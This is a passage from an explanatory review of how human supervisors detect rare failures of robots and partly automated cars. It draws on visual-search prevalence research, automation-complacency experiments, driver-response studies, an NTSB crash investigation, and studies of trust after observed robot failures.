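This supervisor never looks away and knows the failure rate exactly, but still overlooks nine out of ten failures of the most reliable robot. Being more cautious would make things worse. With the criterion of 1.69, the supervisor of that robot would prevent five more crashes in 1,000 encounters but would intervene about 50 more times, and five crashes are only as bad as ten interventions.

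The ideal supervisor catches considerably more missed detections when crashes are worse relative to interventions. If a crash is as bad as ten interventions, the supervisor catches 92, 73 and 42 per cent of missed detections at the three failure rates. If it is as bad as a hundred, as it might be when the obstacle is a child, the supervisor catches 84 per cent even at a failure rate of 1 per cent.

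Better evidence also helps. With a $d'$ of about 3.4 instead of 2, a supervisor could catch 62 per cent of the most reliable robot's failures even if a crash were only twice as bad as an intervention. The 2 is only an illustration, because nobody can estimate $d'$ for McPherson and colleagues' participants without the missing collision counts.

### People looking for rare things

Psychologists have studied the effect of rarity mostly in visual search, where people look for a target among other objects in a picture. The share of pictures that contain a target, called the prevalence, corresponds to a robot's failure rate. *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) reports that people searching pictures a little like luggage scans missed 7 per cent of targets when half the pictures contained one, and 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did.

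Later work suggests that people become more reluctant to report a target when targets are rare, much as the theory recommends. Wolfe and Van Wert (2010), in *Varying target prevalence reveals two, dissociable decision criteria in visual search*, found that observers' criterion shifted with prevalence but their sensitivity did not change. Observers also gave up sooner on pictures without a target when targets were rare.

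Fleck and Mitroff offered a different explanation in *Rare Targets Are Rarely Missed in Correctable Search* (2007). They concluded that people often noticed the rare targets, but had already pressed the "absent" key out of habit. Ten people searched for tools among other objects, and missed 10, 19 and 31 per cent of them at prevalences of 50, 10 and 2 per cent. Ten others, who could press a key to reverse their previous answer, missed only 4, 10 and 10 per cent after corrections. With ten people per group, the experiment can't rule out that rarity still had some effect on those who could correct themselves.

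The figures for the first group allow a rough comparison with an ideal observer. Together with the group's false alarms, they give a $d'$ of about 3.7 at every prevalence. An ideal observer with that sensitivity, who minded both errors equally, would have missed about 3, 10 and 21 per cent of the tools. The increase with rarity is therefore close to what a rational observer would show, but the participants missed more at every prevalence, although their instructions stressed that no tool should get through. (The calculation assumes bell curves of equal width and rests on only about four to seven false alarms at each prevalence.)

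A supervisor doesn't press a key when they leave a robot alone, so they are less likely to make mistakes out of habit. But they have little chance to correct a mistake, since a robot may hit the obstacle half a second after passing its last turning point.

The ideal supervisor also pays attention throughout, which real people don't. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed 60 people who each searched 1,420 displays for a letter T among Ls. A quarter of the displays were followed by a question about whether the person had been thinking about the search or something else. People missed more targets at 10 per cent prevalence than at 50 per cent, but prevalence added little to the statistical models' predictions once the models included mind wandering. Dewis and colleagues still think that prevalence probably has some direct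 effect. They measured mind wandering rather than causing it, so some people may have reported it because they sensed that they had just made a mistake.

Feedback may even reverse the effect of rarity. In *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026), 106 people learned after each display whether they had been right, and they missed more targets when prevalence fell from 80 to 20 per cent. Among another 98 people who received no feedback, misses did not reliably change, but false alarms increased when targets were rare. Cox suggests that people without feedback may suspect they are missing targets and lower their criterion for reporting one.

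Feedback can't be the whole explanation, because two studies that gave none, Fleck and Mitroff's and Dewis and colleagues', still found more misses when targets were rare. Fleck and Mitroff told participants how common targets would be, though, which may have served the same purpose. Cox's result suggests that leaving robots alone and stepping in early could each become a self-sustaining habit for supervisors, because they get clear feedback only when they leave the robot alone.

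People are most likely to miss the rarest targets. *The ultra-rare-item effect*, by Mitroff and Biggs, drew on millions of searches in a screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players spotted 92 per cent of the illegal items that appeared more than 1 per cent of the time, but only 27 per cent of those that appeared less than 0.15 per cent of the time.

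Supervising a robot is more like searching a display that keeps changing. *Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (2022) found that people missed more of whichever kind of target was rarer, even when the total number of targets stayed the same, which general tiredness or boredom can't explain. A supervisor whose robots often get stuck but rarely miss an obstacle might still spot stuck robots reliably but fail to notice when a robot misses an obstacle.

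Under the rule for stepping in, a high cost of failure can justify stepping in even when the failure rate is low. People seem to account for this only partly. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) compared the effects of rewards and prevalence and found that prevalence had the stronger influence, though unequal rewards helped people find rare targets. Supervisors may therefore be too slow to step in when a failure is rare but very costly.

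Attempts to help people find rare targets have had little success. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, Wolfe and other researchers tried seven remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to answer more slowly. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped people find more of the rare targets, and the bursts also increased false alarms. Staged failures might likewise make supervisors more willing to step in without making them better at telling a miss from a detection.

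### Automation that rarely needs help

People in search experiments must respond to every picture, so they at least look at each one, whereas a supervisor with other work may not look at the robot at all. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, studied this problem with a flight simulation. Complacency here means checking an automated system too little because it usually works.

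An earlier report, *Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992), describes an experiment with 24 adults. They kept a target centred with a joystick and managed an aircraft's fuel while an automated system monitored four gauges. Sixteen malfunctions occurred every ten minutes. When the system caught one, a red light came on and the system corrected it. When it missed one, a green "OK" light stayed on and only the shifted pointer on the gauge showed the problem. The participant then had ten seconds to respond.

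For half of the participants, the system's reliability never changed. It missed two of every sixteen malfunctions for some and seven of every sixteen for others. For the other half, it alternated between these two levels every ten minutes. Everyone caught similar numbers of failures in the first ten minutes, but after that the participants whose system had constant reliability caught significantly fewer. Those whose system varied soon caught more than 80 per cent.

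It made no significant difference whether the constant system missed two malfunctions or seven. This is at most weak evidence against the theory, because there were only six people at each level. A miss was also much easier to recognise than it usually is from a robot's path, since a shifted pointer without a red light meant that the system had missed a malfunction. When the evidence is that clear, the failure rate should hardly affect the judgement of anyone who is looking at it.

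The participants who missed failures were therefore probably not looking at the gauges. The 1993 paper supports this, because people who had only the gauges to watch detected failures very efficiently, whatever the system's reliability. The people with constant reliability did no better at the other tasks, so if they looked at the gauges less often to save effort for those tasks, it does not seem to have helped.

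In the last 20 minutes of the 1992 experiment, the automated system stopped catching malfunctions. People who were used to constant reliability then caught more than they had before, but still fewer than the others. They had apparently not fully adjusted to the new failure rate of 100 per cent.

An employee who supervises a delivery robot while doing other work is in a similar position. Even if the robot's motion clearly reveals a missed detection, the robot is safe only if the employee happens to be watching.

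### Learning the failure rate

A supervisor who wants to apply the rule has to know how often the robot fails, and experience is a slow teacher when failures are rare. After ten encounters with a robot that misses one obstacle in five, there is an 89 per cent chance that the supervisor has met at least one miss. For a robot that misses one in a hundred, the chance is 10 per cent. It takes about 60 encounters in a row without a miss to be reasonably sure that a robot misses fewer than one obstacle in twenty, and about 300 to be as sure that it misses fewer than one in a hundred. (In both cases, a robot at the limit would have less than a 5 per cent chance of such a run.)

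People tend to decide much sooner. In *Difficulties in Perceiving and Understanding Simulated Robot Reliability Changes* (Furuya, Battistel and colleagues, 2024), 20 students in virtual reality watched a robot arm sort objects into two bins. Once they felt they understood how reliable it was, they pressed a button, and the arm's success rate changed by 25 or 50 percentage points or stayed the same. They kept watching until they felt confident about the new rate, then said whether it had risen, fallen or not changed.

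Participants were right 67 per cent of the time after a change of 50 points and 48 per cent after a change of 25. When nothing had changed, they were right only 36 per cent of the time, so they usually reported a change that had not happened. They typically decided after five to seven objects, depending on the condition. Those who watched longer tended to be right more often.

Furuya and colleagues argue that people would have done better by simply counting successes. When the success rate rose from 50 to 75 per cent, someone who reported a rise after seeing at least four successes in six would have been right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the participants. But the same person would also have reported a rise in 34 per cent of cases where the rate stayed at 50 per cent. The comparison is therefore unfair to the participants, whose main mistake was to stop watching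 so early.

In some ways the task was easier than a supervisor's, because every success and failure was visible and the changes were very large. A rise in a robot's failure rate from 1 to 5 per cent is only four percentage points, but it lowers the likelihood ratio its supervisor should require from 99 to 19 if a crash is twice as bad as an intervention.

The manufacturer or employer could tell supervisors the rate. *How Users Understand Robot Foundation Model Performance through Task Success Rates* (Sheidlower, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested how people without robotics training use such figures. (A robot foundation model is a general-purpose program that lets a robot attempt many tasks.) The researchers recruited 112 people online and analysed the answers of 101. Each person considered 16 household tasks, such as moving a bottle to a refrigerator, and saw different combinations of success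 rates and descriptions of typical failures. The researchers then showed them a video of the robot succeeding or failing, chosen at random according to its real success rate.

People felt more comfortable with a robot that had a higher success rate, as they should. Of the four kinds of information, only the robot's estimated success rate on the task itself made their predictions more accurate, and they were then right 61.9 per cent of the time. Someone who always predicted success would have been right about 66 per cent of the time, since that was the robots' average success rate. However, Sheidlower and colleagues inferred the predictions from confidence ratings and counted a neutral answer as a prediction of failure, which may have lowered the measured accuracy.

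When people were most confident that the robot would succeed, its stated success rate averaged only about 76 per cent. Whether such confidence is a problem depends on how bad a crash is compared with an intervention. A supervisor can reasonably leave alone a robot with a 24 per cent chance of failure if a crash is twice as bad as an intervention, but not if it is ten times as bad.

Most participants also found descriptions of failures useful, although these didn't improve their predictions. Participants predicted only whether the robot would succeed, so the study could easily have missed a benefit that matters to supervisors. Someone who knows that a robot tends to overlook cardboard knows when to pay attention. An average failure rate can hide this kind of weakness, because a robot that misses 1 per cent of all obstacles might still miss one cardboard box in five. Nineteen participants also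 said that results from another task helped only if the two tasks were similar.

### What a rate of one in five does to an experiment

Researchers have a practical reason to make failures common. To observe 20 missed detections, they need about 100 encounters at a failure rate of 20 per cent, but about 2,000 at 1 per cent. Fleck and Mitroff's participants each had to search 1,000 displays to encounter 20 rare tools.

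If failures were rarer, the number of unnecessary interventions, which is McPherson and colleagues' main measure, could rise or fall. Supervisors who react only to danger, as in the researchers' model, would interrupt the same share of robots that have detected their obstacle. At a failure rate of 1 per cent, 99 robots in every 100 encounters would have detected it instead of 80, so unnecessary interventions would rise by about a quarter. Supervisors who weigh the probability of a miss would instead make almost no unnecessary interventions. Robots that turn early would help the first group even more than they did in the game. They could prevent few unnecessary interventions by the second group, and would mainly help it recognise missed detections.

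In theory, more serious crashes could offset a lower failure rate. In McPherson and colleagues' game, an ideal supervisor needs a likelihood ratio of 4 to justify stepping in. The same ratio would apply to a robot that misses one obstacle in a hundred if a crash were about 26 times as bad as an intervention, and many real crashes are at least that bad. But if people respond more to how often failures happen than to how serious they are, they will still step in less readily with the more reliable robot.

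Frequent failures also keep people alert and let them learn the failure rate quickly. The complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues observed became substantial only after about 20 minutes, and only when people had other tasks. Supervisors are probably at their most watchful in a short game where vehicles keep crashing and they have nothing else to do, so results from such a game may overstate how many failures they would catch in a month with a robot that rarely fails.

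## Drivers watching for hazards an automated car has missed

Drivers of partly automated cars supervise a robot for far longer than a laboratory game lasts, and most of the time the robot needs no help. In a Level 2 car, the automation steers and controls the speed, but the driver remains responsible for noticing hazards and stepping in.

Suppose such a car is approaching a van that has broken down in its lane. The car will slow down if it has detected the van and hold its speed if it hasn't. Unless there is a warning, the driver's main sign of the failure is that the car doesn't slow down. As with the delivery robot's straight path, the driver can't tell from steady speed whether the car has missed the van until the car reaches the point where it would normally start to brake.

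### The view from the driver's seat

In some ways the driver has better evidence than McPherson and colleagues' participants. The driver watches one vehicle instead of a team and sits inside it, so they can feel it start to brake before the distance to the van visibly changes. Some cars also display what they have detected.

Judging the distance is harder for a driver, though. The participants saw vehicles and obstacles laid out on a screen, while a driver looks along the road and relies largely on the size of the van's image, which hardly changes at first. At 25 metres per second (90 km/h), the image of a van two metres wide grows by 0.4 degrees in the second the car takes to close from 100 to 75 metres, and by 2.3 degrees in the second it takes to close from 50 to 25 metres.

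The driver also can only brake or steer, not remove the obstacle, so they have to act while the car is still in its safe set.

### A cruise control that stops braking

Bianchi Piccinini, Lehtonen and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Drivers Respond to Silent Automation Failures?*, studied this situation with 49 drivers in a moving simulator in Gothenburg. The drivers followed a van at 100 km/h, 2.5 seconds behind it. In the first drive, of about 25 minutes, they used ordinary cruise control. It only holds a set speed, so they had to do the braking themselves whenever the van braked.

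In the second drive, drivers used adaptive cruise control, which slows the car to keep its distance from the vehicle in front. The van ahead braked six times. The system responded correctly four times, but in the third and sixth events it continued at 100 km/h without warning. The dashboard showed nothing specific about the system, so drivers could judge its behavior only from the road and the car's motion. The task was therefore similar to the supervisor's problem, except that the obstacle was a moving van that braked rather than a stationary object.

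Drivers took significantly longer to brake when the adaptive system failed than with ordinary cruise control (F(1,46) = 329.53, p < 0.01). With both systems, they responded sooner when the van braked harder. They also responded faster to the second failure than to the first, which suggests they had revised their idea of how far they could rely on the system.

Some of the extra delay was reasonable. With ordinary cruise control, the van's brake lights were reason enough to brake. With the adaptive system, a driver who braked as soon as the van did would often have done so unnecessarily, because the system would usually have handled the situation. A few drivers braked in events that the system was handling correctly, but most waited to see what the car would do.

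After the drives, Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues asked what had first alerted the drivers to a failure. Twenty-seven of the 49 said the car had not braked as they expected. Another 12 said they had got closer to the van than they expected. Nine had not noticed a failure, perhaps because some of them had braked before they could tell that the car wasn't going to. More than half of the drivers therefore reported inferring a fault in the system from a movement the car didn't make, as a supervisor has to, but they couldn't have known whether the fault lay in the car's perception or its brakes.

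The experiment probably understates the delay in real driving. All the drivers had practised on six braking events with ordinary cruise control, and they used the adaptive system only briefly before it failed. The system also failed in one braking event out of three, far more often than a driver would tolerate on the road.

### Predicting the gap and noticing the mismatch

Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues wanted to explain the delay as well as measure it. Their models start from looming, the growth of an object's image as it gets closer. If $\theta$ is the angle that the van's image takes up and $\dot\theta$ is how fast that angle is growing, then

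$$\tau = \frac{\theta}{\dot\theta}$$

is roughly the time left until a collision at the current closing speed. The models use its inverse, $\tau^{-1}$, which rises as the danger does.

In the looming prediction model, the driver constantly predicts how the van's image would grow if the system were working. When the van brakes, even a car that is braking properly gets somewhat closer to it, so the driver expects some looming. Only the excess counts as a mismatch:

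$$\varepsilon(t) = \tau^{-1}_{\text{actual}}(t) - \tau^{-1}_{\text{predicted}}(t)$$

The mismatch then builds up over time in an accumulator $A$, which starts at zero:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} = k\,\varepsilon(t) - m + \text{noise}$$

The driver brakes when $A$ reaches 1. The gain $k$ sets how quickly a mismatch raises $A$, and $m$ stands for all the evidence for or against braking other than looming. A mismatch makes the driver brake only if it is large or lasting.

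The equation has a simple meaning if one leaves out the noise and $m$, which turned out to be small. Since $\tau^{-1}$ is the closing speed divided by the gap, adding up the mismatch over time gives

$$A = k \,\ln\frac{\text{expected gap}}{\text{actual gap}}$$

With the fitted gain of 4.8, $A$ reaches 1 and the driver brakes when the car's actual gap to the van is 81 per cent of the gap expected at that moment.

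In the lower gain model, supervising a machine instead makes drivers less alert. They don't predict what the system will do. They respond to all looming, as they would with ordinary cruise control, but their response builds up more slowly because the gain $k$ is smaller.

The table shows one case, in which the van brakes at 3.5 m/s² until it stops. The calculation uses the fitted parameters without the noise and assumes that a working system would keep exactly 2.5 seconds behind the van. If the car does not brake, it hits the van after 6.3 seconds.

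| Driver | Gain $k$ | Brakes after | Gap left | Braking needed to avoid a crash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cruise control | 4.8 | 2.8 s | 56 m | 3.8 m/s² |
| Adaptive system fails, looming prediction model | 4.8 | 4.0 s | 41 m | 5.7 m/s² |
| Adaptive system fails, lower gain model | 1.6 | 4.5 s | 35 m | 6.9 m/s² |

Under both explanations, the driver waits more than a second longer and can still avoid a crash by braking hard. The difference between the last two rows depends on how a working system is assumed to brake, so it is weak evidence for which explanation is right.

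The experiment did not settle which model is right. The lower gain model scored better on the Akaike information criterion, which rewards a close fit and penalises extra parameters (260.4 against 266.4, where lower is better), mainly because it better matched how widely drivers' response times varied. The looming prediction model made response times too uniform, but it assumed that every driver could predict the system's braking perfectly, and real drivers surely differ in this.

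Other evidence favours the looming prediction model. It matched the average delay with parameters fitted only to the drive with ordinary cruise control, while the lower gain model needed a new gain fitted to the failures. The lower gain model also implies that the delay should be markedly shorter when the van brakes harder. The delay tended to be shorter under harder braking, but not significantly (p = 0.17). Many drivers mentioned what they had expected the car to do, which also supports prediction. Nobody measured how alert the drivers were, and both explanations could be partly right.

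Neither model includes the failure rate explicitly. It could enter through $m$, since a driver who has just seen the system fail has a reason to brake other than looming. That would fit the quicker responses at the second failure, although Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues fitted their models only to the first.

### From a braking van to a stationary one

The same rule can be applied to a stationary van, though the experiment didn't test this. Suppose a car travelling at 25 metres per second normally brakes at 4 m/s² and stops five metres short of the van, which means it starts braking 83 metres away. Until then, the actual and expected gaps are identical, so even an attentive driver has no mismatch to notice. If the car has missed the van, it doesn't brake, and about two seconds later the gap has fallen to 81 per cent of what the driver expects. The car is then 34 metres from the van and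 would have to brake at 9.3 m/s² to stop in time, about as hard as a car can brake on dry asphalt.

A car that normally brakes at only 2 m/s² has to start braking much earlier, 161 metres from the van. A driver who follows the same rule then notices the failure with 65 metres left and can stop in time by braking at 4.8 m/s². Supervisors of McPherson and colleagues' Conservative vehicles had the same advantage.

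### Watching the obstacle and hitting it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports a test-track experiment in which drivers encountered stationary obstacles. All 106 participants worked for Volvo Cars, though not on automated driving. Each sat in a car that steered itself and followed another car at up to 70 km/h. After the automated car had driven almost faultlessly for half an hour, the car in front swerved to reveal either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane. Participants had about three seconds before hitting it.

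The car then braked by itself for 30 of the drivers. For the other 76 it did nothing, and 21 of those drivers (28 per cent) hit the obstacle. Most of the 76 avoided it easily, so the task was possible.

Victor and colleagues had tried to prevent these crashes. Sixteen of the 76 drivers read a manual that stressed their duty to supervise, and five of them crashed. The other 60 had half an hour of training, with videos explaining that the car did not detect objects on the road, and 16 of them crashed. Reminders to watch the road reduced long glances away from it, and reminders to hold the wheel also worked. But nine of the 30 drivers who received reminders crashed, compared with seven of the 30 who didn't. Seven of those nine had their hands on the wheel beforehand.

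Victor and colleagues propose that drivers saw the obstacle but mistakenly expected the car to deal with it. In the group with the fullest training, 11 of the 16 who crashed said they had realised too late that they needed to act. One driver who hit the bag had been about to steer but thought the car would. Drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle the situation at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others.

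This fits a supervisor who reasons from a wrong internal model. For the 30 drivers whose car braked by itself, braking began two seconds before impact, so even a working car would have shown no sign of detecting the obstacle in the first second after it appeared. A driver who expected such late braking and followed the rule from the cruise control study would brake 0.8 seconds before impact, which is too late to stop from 70 km/h but might leave time to swerve.

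The phrase "eyes on threat" in the study's title does not fully describe every driver who crashed. The five drivers in the manual-only group who crashed kept their eyes on the road throughout the last five seconds. But among the 16 who crashed after the training, 38 per cent glanced away at least once in that time, compared with 7 per cent of those who avoided the obstacle. Inattention may have contributed to some crashes. Drivers also gave their explanations and trust ratings afterwards, when "I trusted the car" was an easy way to explain doing nothing.

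The setting may have encouraged people not to intervene. They knew they were in an experiment, two test leaders were on board, and some who crashed said that hitting the target would probably not have been dangerous. Two of the five who crashed in the manual-only group had decided not to intervene, and they might have decided differently on a public road.

Another event in the study suggests that drivers may fail to respond even when evidence of a fault appears in time. Fifteen minutes into the drive, the car drifted into the next lane for the 16 drivers in the manual-only group. The car's movement revealed the fault, and the drivers had at least eight seconds to respond, but six did nothing. These six may have thought the lane change was planned, or wanted to see whether the car would correct itself.

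Wiggerich's *Development of a Performance-Based Procedure for SAE Level 2 Driver Engagement Assessments* reports a similar test that, unlike Victor and colleagues' study, included a comparison with manual driving. On a German test track, 20 people used Tesla's Autopilot and 19 drove the same model of car themselves. When the car in front swerved to reveal a stationary target, three of the Autopilot users hit it and none of the manual drivers did, but this difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.079). At their closest, Autopilot users were on average 1.3 seconds from a collision and manual drivers 3.8 seconds, which was a statistically significant difference.

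Part of this difference may come from how closely people followed. Wiggerich set Autopilot to its shortest following distance, while manual drivers chose their own, so the Autopilot users may have started with less room. The car also issued a collision warning and began emergency braking if the driver reacted too late, so the failure wasn't completely silent.

*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a 2026 simulator study, supports the earlier work on delayed responses. Drivers made their first evasive manoeuvre significantly later with Level 2 automation than in manual driving, and came closer to a collision. The automation had no consistent effect on when they first looked at the hazards. The only significant difference in first looks involved a pedestrian who never became a danger, and the researchers suspect that it arose by chance. Drivers thus seem to have seen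 the hazards about as early as in manual driving but waited longer to act, as one would expect if they were giving the car a chance to respond. The study doesn't show what the drivers believed the car had detected.

### Forty minutes on watch

A supervisor has to see a hazard before they can tell whether the car has missed it. Greenlee, DeLucia and Newton (2018), in *Driver Vigilance in Automated Vehicles*, asked people to watch for hazards during a 40-minute drive in a simulated automated car. Participants detected fewer hazards as the drive went on and reacted more slowly to those they did detect. By the end, they detected 30 per cent fewer than at the start, according to Space Daily's *Will automated vehicles take the stress out of driving?* (2018).

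Greenlee and colleagues' participants rated watching for hazards as demanding and stressful, and found it hard to stay engaged. This differs from the complacency that Parasuraman and colleagues observed, because Greenlee and colleagues' participants got worse at spotting hazards even though they had no other task to attend to.

The researchers followed this up with 60 licensed drivers, telling them they would not need the steering wheel or pedals. The drivers had to distinguish vehicles that had stopped safely at junctions from hazards, which were vehicles that had stopped partly in the driver's lane. Rice University's *Warning automated cars and their operators fail to detect dangers* (2019) reports that the drivers often failed to spot hazards the car had missed, and did worse the longer they rode. Greenlee told KTTZ, a Texas radio station, that the size of the decline had surprised him.

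That is a judgement about another vehicle's position, not about what the automated car has detected. A participant could do the task perfectly without paying any attention to how their own car was moving. The studies therefore measure the step before the inference, and any decline there adds to the errors that follow. Suppose a driver notices 90 per cent of the hazards their car misses and acts in time on 80 per cent of those. They deal with 72 per cent of the missed hazards. If they later notice 30 per cent fewer, the figure falls to about 50 per cent, even though their judgement is as good as before. (These numbers are invented, apart from the 30 per cent.)

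### A fatal crash in San Antonio

On the evening of 24 February 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E travelling at 75 mph (120 km/h) hit a Honda stopped in the middle lane of a motorway in San Antonio, Texas, killing the Honda's driver. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026), found that the Ford's driver had been using BlueCruise, a Level 2 system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain roads. Neither the car nor the driver braked or steered to avoid the Honda.

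A camera in the Ford had tracked the driver's eyes. In the last five seconds before impact, the car covered about 170 metres. During that time he repeatedly looked at the central screen, for between 1 and 1.6 seconds at a time, where the navigation directions would have appeared. He looked at the road three times, for no more than 0.4 seconds in total. Even if he had braked hard, at 8 m/s², he would have had to start about two seconds before impact to stop in time.

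The car had alerted the driver to look at the road 29 seconds and 8 seconds before the crash. But it gave an alert only after he had looked away for at least five seconds without a break, and a 0.2-second glance at the road was enough to restart the count. In the final five seconds, the monitoring system classified him as attentive.

The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the driver's distraction, which it attributed to overreliance on the automation. It named the car's inability to detect and respond to the Honda as a contributing factor. Moments earlier, a driver who was controlling her own speed had narrowly avoided the same Honda by changing lanes, so an attentive person could see it barely in time.

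The crash shows that a driver can learn little from the feel of the car's motion alone. The driver could feel the Ford holding its speed all the way to the Honda, but steady speed is a sign of a missed detection only to someone who knows there is something to brake for. He told the police that he had seen "a black thing, and that's about all".

This driver hardly looked at the road, so he probably never had to decide whether the car had detected the Honda. We therefore can't tell from this crash how well drivers interpret a car's failure to slow down. We also can't tell whether he would have stepped in if he had seen the Honda earlier, or would have waited for the car to brake, as some of Victor and colleagues' drivers did. Crash investigations also can't be used to estimate how often drivers step in successfully, because they only cover cases where a crash happened.

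The car's records are also incomplete. Emergency braking was switched on but never triggered, which the NTSB takes to mean that the system detected no hazard ahead. The module that should have stored the sensor readings and camera images recorded nothing about the crash, possibly because it lost power. Investigators therefore can't tell whether the sensors missed the Honda or detected it and the software discounted it. The driver didn't recall a collision warning, and the missing data would have shown whether the car gave one.

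About two weeks later, the driver said he had definitely been paying attention to the road, according to Ford's notes of the conversation. The eye-tracking data contradict this, at least for the last five seconds. Researchers who ask drivers why they did or didn't step in have reason to treat the answers with caution, including those that support the idea of a mistaken expectation.

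## How observed failures change trust and intervention

People's answers about trust can mislead, like the San Antonio driver's account of his own attention, because people may say they trust a robot and still keep a finger on the stop button. Researchers studying how seeing a failure affects supervisors therefore have to separate what people say about a robot from what they do with it.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

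Trust is the supervisor's attitude that the robot will help them reach their goals when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the robot alone. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe two ways reliance goes wrong. Misuse is relying on automation inappropriately, which can lead supervisors to overlook failures. Disuse is rejecting what automation can do, which can lead them to intervene unnecessarily.

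Lee and See argue that trust matters most when a system is too complex for people to understand completely. A supervisor who can't see the robot's map is in that position.

*The more you know* (2019) uses a definition in which a person's trust is calibrated when it corresponds exactly to what the system can do. Reliance can also be compared with what the system can do, but it may not match even when trust does. For example, a supervisor might correctly believe that a robot misses one obstacle in five, consider a crash as bad as ten interventions, and be unable to wait for better evidence. That supervisor should step in every time, and so not rely on the robot at all, even though their trust is calibrated.

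The number of interventions is a poor measure of trust on its own. In McPherson and colleagues' game, interventions fell without a significant rise in trust ratings.

### Interventions that teach the supervisor nothing

Distrust could sustain itself because a supervisor who steps in rarely finds out whether the robot needed help. If a supervisor doubts the robot and steps in before it can turn, they never see that it would have turned, so they keep doubting it.

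Suppose an employee and a colleague have each seen the delivery robot miss two boxes in ten encounters. A software update then fixes the fault, and the robot would avoid all of the next 40 boxes. The colleague leaves it alone and sees 40 successes, for a record of two misses in 50, or 4 per cent. The employee steps in early 36 times and sees only four successes, for a record of two misses in 14, or 14 per cent. If the employee also counts every intervention as a miss prevented, the record becomes 38 misses in 50, or 76 per cent.

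If a crash is as bad as ten interventions, stepping in is worthwhile whenever a miss is more than 10 per cent likely. The colleague will therefore continue to leave the robot alone until its motion suggests a miss, while the employee will keep stepping in early and so keep learning very little. Both follow a rule that leaves out the value of what a supervisor can learn by waiting.

Excessive reliance is easier to correct, because the robot will eventually crash, though with a reliable robot that may take hundreds of encounters.

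No published experiment seems to have tested this argument directly. Whenever a robot turns before the supervisor would have stepped in, the supervisor learns that it can cope, so the loop should be weaker with robots that turn earlier.

### Betting on a robot arm

Researchers know more about what happens when people do see a failure. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm whose task was to put a plastic bottle in a bin. Before each of three videos, participants bet two dollars of their payment on either the robot or a coin toss, and rated their confidence in the bet from 1 to 5. The rating counted as positive for a bet on the robot and negative for a bet on the coin, so scores ranged from −5 to +5.

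Depending on the participant, the first video showed a failure, a failure followed immediately by a success, or a success alone. The table gives the average change in score from the bet before this video to the bet after it. The standard errors are between 0.7 and 0.9.

| What the robot did | Failure only | Failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Slip: pushed the bottle instead of picking it up | −3.40 | +0.23 |
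| Lapse: froze for 15 seconds and gave up | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Mistake: put a marker pen in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Mistake: put a stapler in the bin | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Mistake: put a reusable thermos in the bin | +0.19 | +1.93 |

People who saw only a success raised their score by 1.31. The ranking of the failures is uncertain because the differences between them narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple tests (q = 0.068). The effect of a success is much clearer. If the robot later finished the task, the type of failure beforehand made no detectable difference.

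All participants then watched two more successes, after which 95 per cent favoured the robot over the coin with a confidence of at least 3. Those whose first video had ended in failure still gave lower scores on average (3.88 against 4.58). But they had also seen one fewer success, so the gap may not be a lasting effect of the failure.

This quick recovery is weak evidence of how soon a supervisor should relax. Participants were right to bet on a robot that had succeeded in two out of three attempts over a coin. But three attempts can't establish that a robot fails less than 10 per cent of the time, which a supervisor may need to know before leaving it alone. The measure also can't easily distinguish a robot that works 80 per cent of the time from one that works 99 per cent, since both are much better bets than a coin.

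Violette and colleagues call their measure perceived reliability, not trust, and their participants could not intervene. They point out that a supervisor who saw the arm pick up the stapler might stop it, and would then never see it succeed. This is the same loss of evidence as in the argument about unnecessary interventions.

### What the failures looked like and what caused them

Slips, lapses and mistakes are categories from research on human error, and participants could judge them only from what they saw the arm do. A perception failure could cause any of them. A robot that misjudged the bottle's position might push it, one that lost track of the bottle might freeze, and one that mistook the thermos for the bottle would throw the thermos away. None of these perception failures occurred in the videos, because a person was controlling the arm remotely, but Violette and colleagues did not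 tell participants this.

The mistakes are still the failures most like a missed detection, because the movement itself looks normal. An arm that throws away a thermos instead of a bottle moves just as smoothly, and a robot that has failed to detect a box drives as if its path were clear. Of the people who saw the thermos go into the bin and the bottle stay on the table, 42 per cent said the robot had succeeded. A participant who saw the stapler video believed in the robot's abilities but was "not so sure it will pick up the right item".

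A supervisor can take smooth driving as good evidence that a robot's motors and steering work, but not that the robot has detected what lies ahead. If a robot's apparent physical skill raises people's general opinion of it, they may be slow to suspect perception failures. The betting study hints at this, but its ranking is too uncertain to establish it.

### When a freeze is harmless

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, found nearly the opposite ranking. In their laboratory, 54 people each solved six tangram puzzles with a robot, taking turns placing pieces. The robot failed in the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or closed its gripper too loosely to pick up a piece.

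Participants who experienced all three failures rated freezing as the least severe. They considered the wrong placement and the failed grasp about equally bad. In the betting study, by contrast, freezing caused the second-largest drop and wrong objects the smallest.

Much of the conflict between the two studies is explained by whether the robot finished its task. The tangram robot always placed its piece after the pause, and one participant described the freeze as "processing time". The arm in the betting study gave up, but when it froze and then succeeded, people's scores rose. In both studies, then, a pause did little harm if the robot finished the job. The robot's errors also affected participants differently. A misplaced triangle got in the way of people who still had pieces to place, while people watching a video did not have to retrieve the stapler themselves.

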